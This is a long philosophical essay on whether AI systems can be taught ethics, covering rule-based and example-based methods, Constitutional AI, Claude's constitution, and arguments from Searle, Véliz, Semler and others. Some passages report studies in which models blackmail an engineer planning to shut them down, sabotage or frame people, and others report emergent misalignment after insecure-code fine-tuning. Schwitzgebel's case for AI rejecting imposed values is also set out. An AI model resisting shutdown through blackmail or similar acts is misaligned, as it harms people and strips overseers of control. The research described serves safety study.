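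For ethics, Ryle thought that training wasn't enough either. A man can forget his Latin through lack of practice, but it would be ridiculous for him to excuse a theft by saying he had forgotten the difference between right and wrong. Learning that difference includes coming to care about it. Ryle wrote, in a passage quoted in *Repertoires and abilities* (2009), that we have learned standards of conduct when, under the influence of others, "we too have come to care deeply about the things they care deeply about". *Ars Docendi* explains that he thought the lack of college courses in fair-mindedness and loyalty showed only that academic instruction is a small part of teaching, not that nobody can teach these virtues.

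Plato and Aristotle suggest a test of teaching that we can apply to a machine without settling whether it can care about anything. A pupil has been taught, and not merely conditioned, if he can apply the lesson to new cases and see why it holds. Suppose a teacher tells a boy not to copy Tom's answers in a maths test. If he copies Tom's history essay the next day, he has learned about maths tests but not about cheating. If he refuses to look at Tom's work even when the teacher asks the class to work in pairs, he hasn't seen that copying was wrong because a test should show what each pupil knows.

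A machine passes the second part of this test, in a sense we can check, if its conduct follows the reason for the lesson. We can test this by changing one fact at a time, as with the sales assistant and its confused customers. A learner can pass in some situations and fail in others, so teaching may succeed only partly.

### Writing rules into a machine

In what machine ethicists call a "top-down" method, designers start from principles and build a machine to apply them. In the mid-2000s, Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen built a small program of this kind called Jeremy, after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Bentham held that the right action is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over displeasure for everyone it affects. The user enters the possible actions, whom each would affect, roughly how much each person would like or dislike the result, and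 how likely that is. The program multiplies each amount by its likelihood, adds up these figures for each action and recommends the action with the highest total.

Suppose we score mild pleasure as 1 and mild displeasure as −1, and a user asks Jeremy whether to sell Edith the package. Say the sales manager has a 0.8 chance of being pleased. Edith will be displeased if she notices the charge, but the user thinks there is a 0.2 chance of that. The total for selling is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The total for not selling is 0, so Jeremy recommends the sale.

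A follower of Bentham would object that the user's list left out what else Edith could have done with £25 a month, and the harm to other customers if the company gets used to cheating people. Jeremy can't detect such omissions. It can handle any new case if someone supplies the numbers, but this is programming rather than teaching, because the user does most of the moral thinking and the reason for caring about pleasure exists only in the programmers' minds. A real advantage is that anyone who disagrees with Jeremy's recommendation can find the number that produced it.

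Rules also conflict. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, give the example of lying to protect a loved one's feelings, where the rule against lying conflicts with the rule against hurting people. They argue that AI is bad at applying abstract rules in such cases, and that a top-down method gives too much influence to the values of the researchers who choose the rules. Difficulty applying abstract rules is more of a problem for a program like Jeremy than for a current language model, which can often work out what a general rule implies, though that doesn't settle whether any set of rules could be complete.

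### Learning from people's judgements

Jiang and colleagues took the opposite, "bottom-up" approach of learning from examples. They borrowed the idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that one could discover the principles behind people's moral judgements by collecting their verdicts on many cases. Their system, Delphi, predicts whether people would approve of an action described in a few words.

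Jiang and colleagues first compiled 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, which they called the Commonsense Norm Bank. Most came from existing collections in which crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, had judged actions such as ignoring a phone call. Software converted these into questions and answers. The researchers then took a language model with 11 billion parameters, already trained on common-sense questions, and trained it to produce the crowdworkers' answers, using the same penalty for poor predictions as in pretraining.

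Delphi's verdicts matched the crowdworkers' on 92.8 per cent of situations that weren't in its training data. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 60.2 per cent, or 82.8 per cent when its prompt included examples, and the later GPT-4 scored 79.5 per cent without examples. The comparison favours Delphi, because its training and test situations came from the same collection, while the other models had to infer what kind of verdict the crowdworkers would give. Delphi reached 86.9 per cent after training on a thousandth of the examples, which suggests that the underlying model had already learned a good deal about right and wrong.

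Unlike Jeremy, Delphi could generalise to new cases. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations to test this. When an added detail changed people's judgement, Delphi's answer changed in the same direction every time, and by a similar amount in 74.5 per cent of cases.

People sent Delphi more than four million queries after Jiang, Hwang and colleagues put it on a public website, according to their paper *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). Users soon got bad answers from it, some of which Colin Allen, who co-wrote *Moral Machines*, and Brett Karlan describe in Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. An early version of Delphi condemned violently mashing potatoes to feed your children, apparently because crowdworkers dislike violence. It approved of spending $15 million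 on your own children's Christmas presents and objected only at $15 billion. Users could also get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts by adjusting the wording.

Jiang and colleagues measured the biases more systematically. They combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people to get about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted any disagreement as a mistake. Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of them, most often when the people were poor, homeless or from countries such as North Korea. When the statements said "should have the right" instead of "have the right", it disagreed with only 0.2 per cent. Delphi had apparently learned both that the world is unfair and that people commonly think it should be fairer. It also treated eating with your left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive. Most of the crowdworkers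 were educated white Americans.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to the whole idea of teaching a machine ethics from people's judgements. They note that many of the situations in Delphi's data came from Reddit, many of those from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and that some of the judgements aren't moral ones. Delphi's answer for drinking soy milk if you are allergic to soy was "It's bad", which is health advice. They also argue that a system can at best reproduce the opinions people held when they supplied its data, whereas ethics develops as people argue and change their minds. For example, a model trained on the average opinion of 1850 would have labelled as acceptable some things we now condemn.

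Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a model of people's moral judgments, not of what is right. Talat and colleagues reply that "it's wrong" is a verdict about what people ought to do, whatever Delphi's makers intended. Their objection seems fair when a user asks for advice. Delphi's verdicts also come without reasons, so it is hard to tell whether its verdict on the bear depended on the child's life or only on the words "to save".

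Rawls later decided that judgements weren't enough, and that people should use principles and judgements to correct each other until the two fit together. Jiang and colleagues built a version of Delphi on this pattern. For a query such as "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good", the system collects Delphi's verdicts on the whole phrase, reworded versions and its parts. It adds verdicts from ten written moral rules, including a rule against killing. A separate program then finds the combination of verdicts that breaks the fewest logical connections, and in this case the result is a condemnation. The combined system is easier to inspect than the original Delphi, but people still had to choose the rules. Allen and Karlan also think that neither rules nor examples are enough alone.

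### Training on written principles

Language models can respond to instructions in ordinary sentences, so developers don't have to turn principles into numbers, as they did for Jeremy. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a method developed at Anthropic that trains a model on a list of about ten principles, called its constitution. The method partly replaces the human raters used in ordinary post-training.

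The researchers started with a model that earlier training had made helpful but not careful, and gave it requests that invited harmful replies. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers' software then told the model to identify ways in which its reply was harmful, unethical or illegal, and the model wrote in its critique that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. The software then told it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and the new reply advised against hacking. The software could repeat these steps several times, drawing a principle at random each time. The researchers then trained a model on the requests paired with the final replies.

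The second stage resembles the ordinary method with a reward model, except that an AI system compares the replies. The newly trained model writes two replies to each request, and another model answers a multiple-choice question about them based on one of the principles, such as which reply is less harmful. The probabilities it gives to the two options become training data for a reward model, which then guides reinforcement learning. Human raters still judged which replies were helpful. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm, and equally helpful. It was also less evasive when it refused requests, and it explained its objections.

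The critique contains a reason, but the software discards it before training. The model learns from the final replies, which may not repeat the reason, so this first version of the method was closer to teaching by example than its name suggests. Bai and colleagues also admitted that they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and thought a wider group should choose them in future.

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has since moved away from training Claude on simple principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response, and now tries to teach it why it should act in certain ways. According to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the constitution the company published in January 2026 has 84 pages and is written mainly for Claude.

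Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures". Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to construct the rules itself and to find the best action where no rule fits. It compares this to trusting experienced professionals to use their judgement instead of giving them a checklist. It still lists a few things that Claude should never do, but explains these too, because it wants Claude to "understand and ideally agree with" the reasoning. Anthropic accepts that firm rules can make a model's conduct more predictable.

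This is close to the standard for teaching that the boy with the maths test had to meet. But the constitution only states what Anthropic hopes for, and a model could learn to quote all 84 pages without behaving any better.

### What carries over to new cases

Anthropic's researchers had earlier studied how much written guidance a model needs. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained two preference models, or reward models, each with 175 billion parameters. For the first, they wrote four principles against each of five traits, including a stated desire for power and a stated desire for self-preservation. For the second, the only guidance was to choose what is best for humanity. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions, such as whether the assistant would say that it ought to shape the world to serve its goals.

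The single general principle worked almost as well as the specific ones at discouraging these traits. The preference model that used it was also better at detecting ordinary harmful replies than one trained on human feedback. When Kundu and colleagues used this principle to train an assistant, crowdworkers judged the assistant almost as helpful and harmless as one trained on a detailed constitution. Specific principles still gave finer control over particular harms. Only the larger models generalised well. These results concern what the assistants said they wanted, which is limited evidence of what they would do.

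According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a few words can have such a large effect because the model fills in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its original training text. The paper also treats this as a criticism, because the model may favour the outlooks that were most common in that text, and nobody can easily see this before people start using it. Socrates makes a similar claim about human learning in the *Meno*. He questions an uneducated slave boy until the boy works out how to double the area of a square, and concludes that the knowledge was in him all along. With a language model, we know the knowledge came from training. A short principle depends on a great deal of this earlier learning, which nobody supervised as moral education.

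Anthropic has also tested whether reasons make a difference. Its researchers had found that models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. For example, a model working as an email assistant might discover that the engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair, and threaten to expose him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of further training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it then chose to blackmail someone, sabotage a rival's research or frame someone for a crime.

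| Further training | Rate of bad conduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22 per cent |
| About 10,000 examples in which an assistant avoids a similar temptation | 15 per cent |
| Similar examples in which the assistant also reasons about its values | About 3 per cent |
| Nearly three times as much of the same material | About 1 per cent |
| A much smaller set in which the assistant advises users about their own dilemmas | About 1 per cent |
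| The same advice without a final rewriting to fit the constitution | 19 per cent |

In the second and third rows, the assistant in the examples always does the right thing. The main change was that it explained its reasons more fully, and the rate fell by a further 12 points. The advice data is better evidence of teaching because it is so unlike the test. In it, a user asks what to do about a problem such as a copyright dispute, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer. After training on these conversations, Claude was less likely to blackmail anyone itself.

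Anthropic drilled Sonnet 4.5, a later model, on situations similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in quite different situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no training on situations like the test. The blackmail test alone would have made Sonnet 4.5 seem to have learned more than it had.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably, which reduced blackmail in one test from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. However, a model trained this way may give different answers when asked about its own beliefs and about Claude's, which the researchers take as a sign that it hasn't fully adopted the character. They also acknowledge that a rate of zero on their tests doesn't guarantee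 good conduct elsewhere.

The examples with reasons were probably also better written in other respects, so the table can't isolate the effect of reasons. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), also working with Anthropic researchers, ran a cleaner comparison in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of a small language model on documents explaining a preference for certain cheeses. In one set the reason was that good things should be affordable, and in the other it was loyalty to American culture. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. The copy trained on the affordability documents went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics. Because the conversations were the same, the difference must have come from the reasons.

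The same method worked on the temptation tests. Training on documents about the principles, then on conversations that applied them, reduced bad conduct from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Training only on conversations with written-out reasoning reduced it to 48 and 14 per cent. But with enough of these conversations, one model did about as well without the documents. So explaining the principles first may be a quicker way to get the same result, at least on a test this easy.

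Li and colleagues also tested whether rules need reasons. They wrote five rules, then added either explanations or detailed sub-rules, keeping the two additions the same length. Both reduced bad conduct. With the bare rules, one model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action in 20 per cent of cases. The rate was 12 per cent with the sub-rules and 2 per cent with the explanations. For a second model, the rates were 6 per cent with the bare rules, 2 per cent with the sub-rules and 0 per cent with the explanations. This supports Anthropic's preference for explaining rules, though detailed rules also helped.

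Models can generalise bad lessons as well. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and receives insecure code without any warning. Although the examples had nothing to do with ethics in general, the fine-tuned model's answers to open-ended questions sometimes included dangerous advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, while none of the original model's were. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

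Betley and colleagues then changed the user's request so that the insecure code was for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the model trained on it didn't become broadly misaligned. The most likely explanation is that the model trained on the original examples had learned what kind of assistant would secretly give people bad code, and behaved like that assistant elsewhere. So a model may draw a moral lesson from examples that nobody meant as moral instruction.

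Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that some questions bring out much more misalignment than others after narrow training. The model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training partly predicted how badly it would answer afterwards. So the result depends on what the model had learned earlier as well as on the new examples. Training a model on good values can have side effects too. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) reports training models on single values from a set of 66 and measuring the effects on the others. The model's internal activity while applying a value predicted these effects much better than the wording of the value did. Developers who look only at the wording of their principles may therefore miss how a model will connect them.

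### Education or indoctrination

Training might be able to give a machine lasting values, but that leaves open whether people should do it. In *Against the "Value Alignment" of Future Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a button that would make your child a "value-clone" who never left your religion, changed political sides or adopted different customs. He thinks pressing it would grossly violate the child's autonomy, and that we would have a similar relationship to any superintelligent AI we created. He concludes that we should welcome such a system's ability to go beyond our values instead of forcing it to conform to them.

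Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, doesn't think making the system happy would solve the problem. He considers AI servants who want nothing more than to serve people and take great pleasure in it. If they were persons, meaning they had moral standing like ours, he thinks we would have created the equivalent of a race of masters and a race of slaves. In his view, a person with self-respect should be ready to reject other people's values, and even to rebel if sufficiently oppressed.

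Parents don't wait until a three-year-old can weigh the arguments before teaching him not to hit his sister, and a child whose parents refused to influence him would pick up values from somewhere else. A language model is in the same position, since it absorbs values of every kind in pretraining, and a company that trained it no further would still be responsible for the result. Bai and colleagues similarly argue that developers of a general AI system can't avoid choosing some principles for it, even if they leave them unstated.

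Schwitzgebel could accept all this, because his objection is to the guarantee. Ordinary parents influence a child, but he also meets teachers, friends and books, and he may reject what his parents taught him. Good parents want him to be able to. So education differs from indoctrination partly in whether the learner can later question the lesson. A developer has far more control than a parent, because a developer can retrain a model that rejects a value until it no longer does.

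How much this matters morally depends on whether the system is a moral patient. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, mention the possibility that AI systems that are moral patients would be owed some autonomy in determining their own values. Changing how a chess program plays doesn't wrong it, but the blackmail tests are a less comfortable case. The document that Li and colleagues used to discourage blackmail draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage the model to be calm about being replaced. This is a sensible safety measure if the model is only a tool, but it looks a lot like training the happy servant if the model is a person.

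There is also a case for controlling AI systems even if some of them are persons. One model may hold millions of conversations, so a mistaken value could do more harm in a model than in one child. The emergent misalignment results show that developers can instil such values by accident. Parents also correct children whose judgement they can't yet trust. These reasons justify keeping the ability to retrain a system while people can't check its values, but they don't justify the permanent guarantee that Schwitzgebel objects to.

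The cheese experiment suggests that explaining the reasons for a rule may not be enough to avoid indoctrination, even though giving reasons is how we treat people whose judgement we respect. Two copies of the same model received opposite kinds of reasons, and each adopted the values that came with the reasons it was given. A pupil who would accept either explanation equally easily hasn't judged whether it is a good one. But people are also suggestible, especially when young, and the experiment used a small model and harmless values. A better test of education would give a system bad reasons for a bad rule and find out whether it could reject them.

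## The argument that a system without a mind cannot be taught ethics

To reject a bad reason, a pupil has to understand it and care whether it is good. Many people think a machine has no mind and so can do neither, and they conclude that nobody can teach it ethics. Their argument has the following form, where X is whatever they think an ethical being must have.

1. Nothing can be ethical unless it has X.
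2. Nothing can have X unless it has a mind.
3. Running a program is not enough to give anything a mind.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough to make anything ethical.

On this argument, no program can make a system ethical, because it would also have to give the system a mind. Training a model changes only the program it runs, so if teaching a model ethics means making it ethical, training can't teach it ethics.

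The premise about programs is the denial of strong AI in Searle's sense. Someone who says that a machine can't be ethical without strong AI may be relying on this argument, but that claim still isn't quite right. On this argument, being ethical requires a mind, and Searle allowed that a machine might get one from its physical construction, so a machine could be ethical even if strong AI were false. If strong AI were true, the right program would give a system a mind, but existing models might not run that program, so they wouldn't necessarily be ethical.

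Searle had already assumed perfect answers, so human-level ability doesn't affect the premise about programs. It would be a problem for the argument only if X were an ability, and most people who use the argument think X is something more.

### The Chinese Room with moral questions

Suppose a nurse writes to the Chinese Room for advice. A colleague has given a patient twice the correct dose of a drug. The patient seems well, and the colleague, who is already on a final warning, has begged the nurse to keep quiet. The man inside matches the symbols and hands back a reply in Chinese. The nurse reads that the patient needs monitoring and has a right to know, and that she must make sure the mistake is reported, though she could first give her colleague the chance to report it. She writes back that the colleague has just done so. The next reply no longer mentions reporting and only gives good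 advice on supporting a frightened colleague.

The man has learned to match shapes but nothing about honesty. If he worked in a hospital at weekends and a friend there made the same mistake, he would be no more likely to report it than before he entered the room. If the programmers replaced his rulebook with one that advised nurses to hide their mistakes, he wouldn't notice any difference. He has a mind, so it isn't enough for the system to contain a mind somewhere; that mind has to understand what the advice is about. If bad advice killed a patient, we wouldn't blame the man, because he didn't know he was giving advice.

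The room as a whole does better. Its advice changes when the colleague reports the mistake, and presumably wouldn't change if the nurse mentioned the colour of his hair. It also handles cases that nobody wrote down in advance. If the rulebook came from training on examples and reasons, then that training changed the room's behaviour and carried over to new cases, which is all we can check of teaching from outside. A supporter of the systems reply can say that the room has learned some ethics, while Searle would say that nothing has, because nothing in the room knows what a patient is.

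*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) also mentions a moral version of the room, in which the man is responsive to moral reasons but lacks moral understanding. This seems to credit the man with too much, since he responds only to shapes, but it may be a fair description of the room as a whole. The example shows that X could be more than one thing, and the people who use the argument disagree about which.

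### Sentience

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that moral agents must be sentient, meaning able to feel at least pleasure and pain. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way but experiences nothing. Véliz's moral zombies would give to charity and betray their friends without feeling empathy or guilt. She thinks algorithms already resemble them in some respects, because they help decide whom to hire, sack or jail.

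In one of Véliz's examples, a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. Even if the zombie moves, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, because it has never felt pain. She says the same of a robot that offers to carry someone's shopping. The robot is following an instruction, and the person's aching arms give it no reason to help, since it has no desire to relieve them and doesn't know what an ache feels like. Véliz doesn't require us to have felt every kind of pain. A person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they know what pain is like in general.

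Véliz claims that any agent able to identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them would have to be sentient, and so would be a full ethical agent. If she is right, nothing fits Moor's category of explicit ethical agents, which reason about ethics without being conscious. Her claim is partly a prediction about performance, which a machine could refute by handling moral problems well. No behaviour could refute her claim about the woman's foot, however.

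Véliz also discusses the objection that algorithms lack moral agency only because they lack general intelligence. She answers that psychopaths have general intelligence and can tell you what other people consider wrong, but have no moral convictions of their own. She adds that if narrow skills were the only obstacle, a chess program that thought chess was frivolous could at least shut itself off in protest. Most psychopaths can feel pain, so they also show that sentience isn't enough for moral agency. Véliz accepts this and claims only that sentience is necessary.

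Semler replies that we often understand why something is wrong without knowing what it is like for the victim. We can't imagine how an octopus experiences suffering, but we understand why it is wrong to make one suffer. In Semler's view, knowing what causes pain, how it affects people and that they want it to stop is enough to see what one ought to do. Véliz would say that we understand the octopus by starting from our own pain. Semler doubts that this explains much, because having been sad doesn't enable someone to understand depression.

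Véliz could answer that everyone in Semler's examples can feel something. Semler admits that nobody has ever met a being with moral understanding but no consciousness, so the claim that one could exist is partly speculative. Véliz's view is most plausible for wrongs that consist in causing pain, and less plausible for wrongs such as ignoring a dead man's will, which may cause no pain.

Véliz also worries that calling algorithms moral agents will let the people who make and use them escape responsibility. She thinks that locking a robot in a cell would be a show rather than a punishment, because the robot doesn't value its freedom. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes and should be able to interpret human blame and respond appropriately. These views are compatible, because blame might correct a robot without punishing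 it. That worry about responsibility is a good reason to be careful with the term "moral agent", but it isn't evidence that an algorithm can't be one.

### Consciousness

A being could be conscious without being sentient, like a car that experienced the road but had no feelings about it. Himma associates moral agency with accountability, and Semler reports that Himma thinks deliberation and understanding require consciousness. If he is right, the room's advice to the nurse involved no deliberation, because nobody was aware of weighing the patient's right to know against the colleague's job.

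Semler asks whether each part of moral action has to involve experience. A woman who takes her passport on a trip to Zurich relies on her belief that Switzerland is a country, but holding this belief doesn't feel like anything. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without any feeling of wanting. If a being could have such beliefs and desires without ever being conscious, it could believe that helping a stranger is right, want to do what is right, and help him for that reason.

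Semler thinks a moral agent needs what Ned Block called access consciousness, meaning that information is available to the rest of the system for uses such as memory and reasoning. A system could have this without experiencing anything. Anthropic's researchers were looking for something similar when they studied how Claude uses the concept of France.

The traveller and the teacher are both conscious, however, and a defender of Himma could say that the traveller's belief counts as a belief only because she could bring it to mind. Semler claims only to have shifted the burden of proof to supporters of the consciousness requirement. *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler 2025) argues that existing AI systems aren't moral agents, because they have no mental states, and so can't act intentionally, and because they have only minimal moral competence. This conclusion is about systems that existed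 before January 2025, but the reasons for it may apply to later ones.

The disagreement between Himma and Semler shows that the argument can fail by using "mind" in a different sense in each premise. If having a mind means having beliefs and desires, Semler can agree that an ethical being needs one. But it is then harder to be sure that no program could provide a mind, because functionalists think the right program would provide beliefs. If having a mind means being conscious, it is easier to doubt that a program is enough, but much less obvious that ethics requires consciousness.

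### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that it would be wrong to fight wars with weapons that select their own targets, even if those weapons made moral decisions as well as humans do. They think that life-and-death decisions require an agent that can act for the right reasons, and that a machine can't. They compare such a weapon to a sociopathic soldier whom moral reasons don't move. Most of us would be uneasy about sending him to war, even if he killed only people he was permitted to kill. But Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that this objection could be outweighed if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

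*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that it is better to use a machine that cannot act for a wrong reason than soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. This is a reasonable defence of using the machine, but it doesn't show that the machine can be taught ethics, because it accepts that the machine has no reasons and treats this as an advantage.

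Semler objects that Purves and his colleagues don't explain why a lack of consciousness would prevent a machine from having reasons. On Semler's account, an agent recognises something as a moral reason if the agent counts it for or against possible actions when evaluating them. Suppose a man can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer way that would injure nobody. He recognises the injury as a reason if he counts it against the short way, whether or not he feels anything about it. A machine could do this too, if it can evaluate actions.

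Semler agrees with Purves and his colleagues that good decisions aren't enough, and argues in the thesis that it is wrong to hand moral decisions to current AI systems, even reliable ones, because this replaces moral actions with mere behaviour. For example, a computer might refuse a prisoner parole when a parole board would have done the same. On Semler's view, this is still wrong because nobody weighed the prisoner's case and refused him for a reason. The officials who chose the computer and its criteria had reasons, but those reasons were not about this prisoner.

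### Commitments of one's own

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, applies the argument to language models. He thinks that an agent must be able to make commitments to be morally responsible. Someone who deliberately deceives another person has committed himself to a course of action, and we can ask him to answer for it, but someone who hurts another person during an epileptic seizure has made no such commitment. In Keshet's view, commitment requires intentionality that doesn't depend on an outside interpreter, and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own. He thinks the two together make up the kind of free will that matters for responsibility, and that language models have neither.

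The "sampling" in Keshet's title is the step in which software draws the next token at random, according to the probabilities the model gives. Suppose our sales assistant is advising customers as confused as Edith about what they need, and at the crucial word it gives "don't" a probability of 0.9 and "do" 0.1. About one customer in ten would then be told to buy the package. Keshet points out that this variation is not a choice, because the model hasn't endorsed either answer.

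He is right that randomness isn't choice, but that does little to show that models can't make commitments. Developers can set the software to always pick the most probable token, and every customer in Edith's position would then get the same advice. This would still leave open whether the model was committed to that advice.

Keshet also argues that models pick up statistical patterns and not meaning, because they learn by predicting the next token in human text, without sampling. This describes pretraining, but in reinforcement learning a model samples its own replies. Keshet's account of how models learn is therefore incomplete, though this doesn't show that models make commitments.

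Even a complete account of a system's mechanism wouldn't settle whether it has commitments. You could describe a nurse's brain as cells that release chemicals without mentioning a reason or a promise. Keshet relies on Searle's claim that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding to get from the mechanism to the absence of commitment. Anyone who rejects that claim because of the systems reply has the same reason to reject Keshet's conclusion.

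The way chatbots work gives Keshet's position some support. A model that promises a customer a refund will have no record of the promise in its next conversation, unless its developers have given it some kind of memory. It is hard to see how it could be committed to something it cannot recall. But this limitation applies only to systems without such memory, not to programs in general.

### A body and a community

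Andrej Zwitter, a philosopher and legal scholar at the University of Klagenfurt, thinks that ethics comes from how humans live. Wiener's *Gewissen lässt sich nicht installieren*, an Austrian magazine article whose title means "You can't install a conscience", reports his view that the sources of ethics include the body, vulnerability, emotions and life with other people. The article compares a chatbot with a child who says sorry because his mother is standing beside him. The child comes to mean it only later, after his first grazed knee and the first friend who won't play with him any more.

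Zwitter says that systems without bodies and social ties can't be ethical in the "strong sense", which requires real moral agency, but that people can train them to be ethical in the "weak sense" of producing acceptable results. His "strong sense" is unrelated to strong AI. His view differs from the others in that a mind might not be enough. A program that became conscious on a server, with no body or companions, would still lack what he thinks ethics develops from. A robot that people could hurt and befriend might have some of it, even if Searle was right that running a program isn't enough to produce a mind.

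Even if human ethics grew out of vulnerability, other ethical beings wouldn't necessarily have to be vulnerable. People may have learned to count on their fingers, but a machine without fingers can add. Zwitter's view is more convincing as an explanation of why people stick to what they have learned. The boy who is rude to his friends loses them, and that hurts him. When raters dislike a chatbot's reply, training changes the chatbot, but as far as anyone knows this doesn't hurt it.

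### Moral agency without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders rejected this approach in 2004. They define an agent as anything that interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. Véliz reports that they defend a "mind-less morality", in which an agent is accountable for any good or evil it causes, but responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. So if a chatbot persuaded somebody to stop taking their medicine, we could call it accountable, and correct it or switch it off, without deciding whether it meant any harm.

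Véliz objects that identifying something as a moral agent already treats it as a proper target of praise and blame. This is partly a dispute about words. Floridi and Sanders can do without X because they mean less by "moral agent" than Véliz and Himma do. The chatbot in my example could be one of their moral agents even if nobody had taught it any ethics. Semler's thesis also distinguishes agents whose actions can be wrong from agents we can hold responsible, but it requires more of both than Floridi and Sanders do. An eight-year-old who steals might be an example of the first kind.

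Behdadi and Munthe think the debate has become stuck between these definitions. They suggest asking instead how far we should include such systems in practices that normally assume responsible participants. Véliz finds this unsatisfying, because if AI systems are not moral agents, somebody else has to take responsibility for what they do.

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) use a more demanding standard from John Rawls. Rawls held that someone counts as a full and equal member of society if they have two "moral powers". One is a capacity for a sense of justice, roughly the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is a capacity for a conception of the good, roughly the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worthwhile in life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience. Véliz would disagree,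 since she thinks we can't have a conception of the good without a feel for what leads to pleasure and satisfaction.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think any present system has these moral powers or that future systems will develop them spontaneously, so developers would have to build them in. They think what DeepMind's researchers called competent AGI would be enough, so the machine wouldn't need to be superhuman. It would need to exist for a long time, however, because people exercise the moral powers over a whole life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think a copy of a model that ran for only a few minutes could be sentient, but they find it much less clear that it could be a person.

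This seriously challenges the claim that ethics requires sentience, but Rawls's account may not answer someone like Searle. Rawls designed it for politics, and wanted citizens to be able to accept it whatever they believed about the mind or the soul. So we can use it to decide how to treat a system that has a sense of justice, but not to determine whether a program that appears to have one really understands justice. People who are sure that artificial persons are impossible might also give up Rawls's account rather than accept its implications, which Lazar briefly defended doing in earlier work.

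The philosopher Alison Hills offers an account of moral understanding that is easier to apply to a machine. As Semler presents it, understanding why something is wrong requires six abilities. Suppose the assistant sold Edith the package, and that this was wrong because she was mistaken about what she needed. Someone who understands why it was wrong can:

- follow another person's explanation of why it was wrong;
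- explain why in their own words;
- conclude that it was wrong, or probably wrong, from the fact that she was mistaken;
- draw the right conclusion in a similar case from similar facts;
- give the right explanation when told only that it was wrong;
- give the right explanation in the similar case.

Semler argues that none of these abilities requires consciousness. We can also test for all of them. A clerk who applied a moral rulebook without thinking might reach the right conclusion about Edith, but would probably fail when asked to explain it or judge a new case.

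The Chinese Room would pass every test, because we have assumed that its answers are as good as a native speaker's. This doesn't prove that the room understands ethics, since Semler describes the abilities as necessary for understanding, not sufficient. Searle could also deny that the room has them. In his view, it only produces symbols that a Chinese reader takes to be an explanation or a conclusion. But if the abilities require a mind, we can't use them to find out whether understanding ethics requires one.

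The list may also leave something out. Semler mentions Sliwa's objection that the list confuses having moral understanding with being able to put it into words, since we sometimes just know that an act is wrong. The six abilities are also all analytical, so a person could have them and still cheat Edith.

### Which senses of "ethical" survive

If the argument is sound, teaching can't make a program deserve blame for cheating Edith, or make it hold back out of concern for her. If Searle is right about symbols, the program couldn't literally reason about her either.

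The assistant could still have good effects and reliable safeguards, and Edith's confusion could change what it does. Developers could train it to sell the package to customers who want it, refuse to sell it to those who are confused, and do the same in situations that nobody foresaw. Keshet accepts that people can judge a model's outputs by moral standards, and Zwitter grants that training can make results acceptable. Brophy, who assumes that language models have no moral agency, goes further and proposes ten criteria for judging how they behave, including sensitivity to context and openness to correction.

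Whether this counts as teaching depends partly on what we mean by the word. The assistant would have learned to act as the reasons require, but if learning a reason means understanding it, the assistant wouldn't have learned the reasons.

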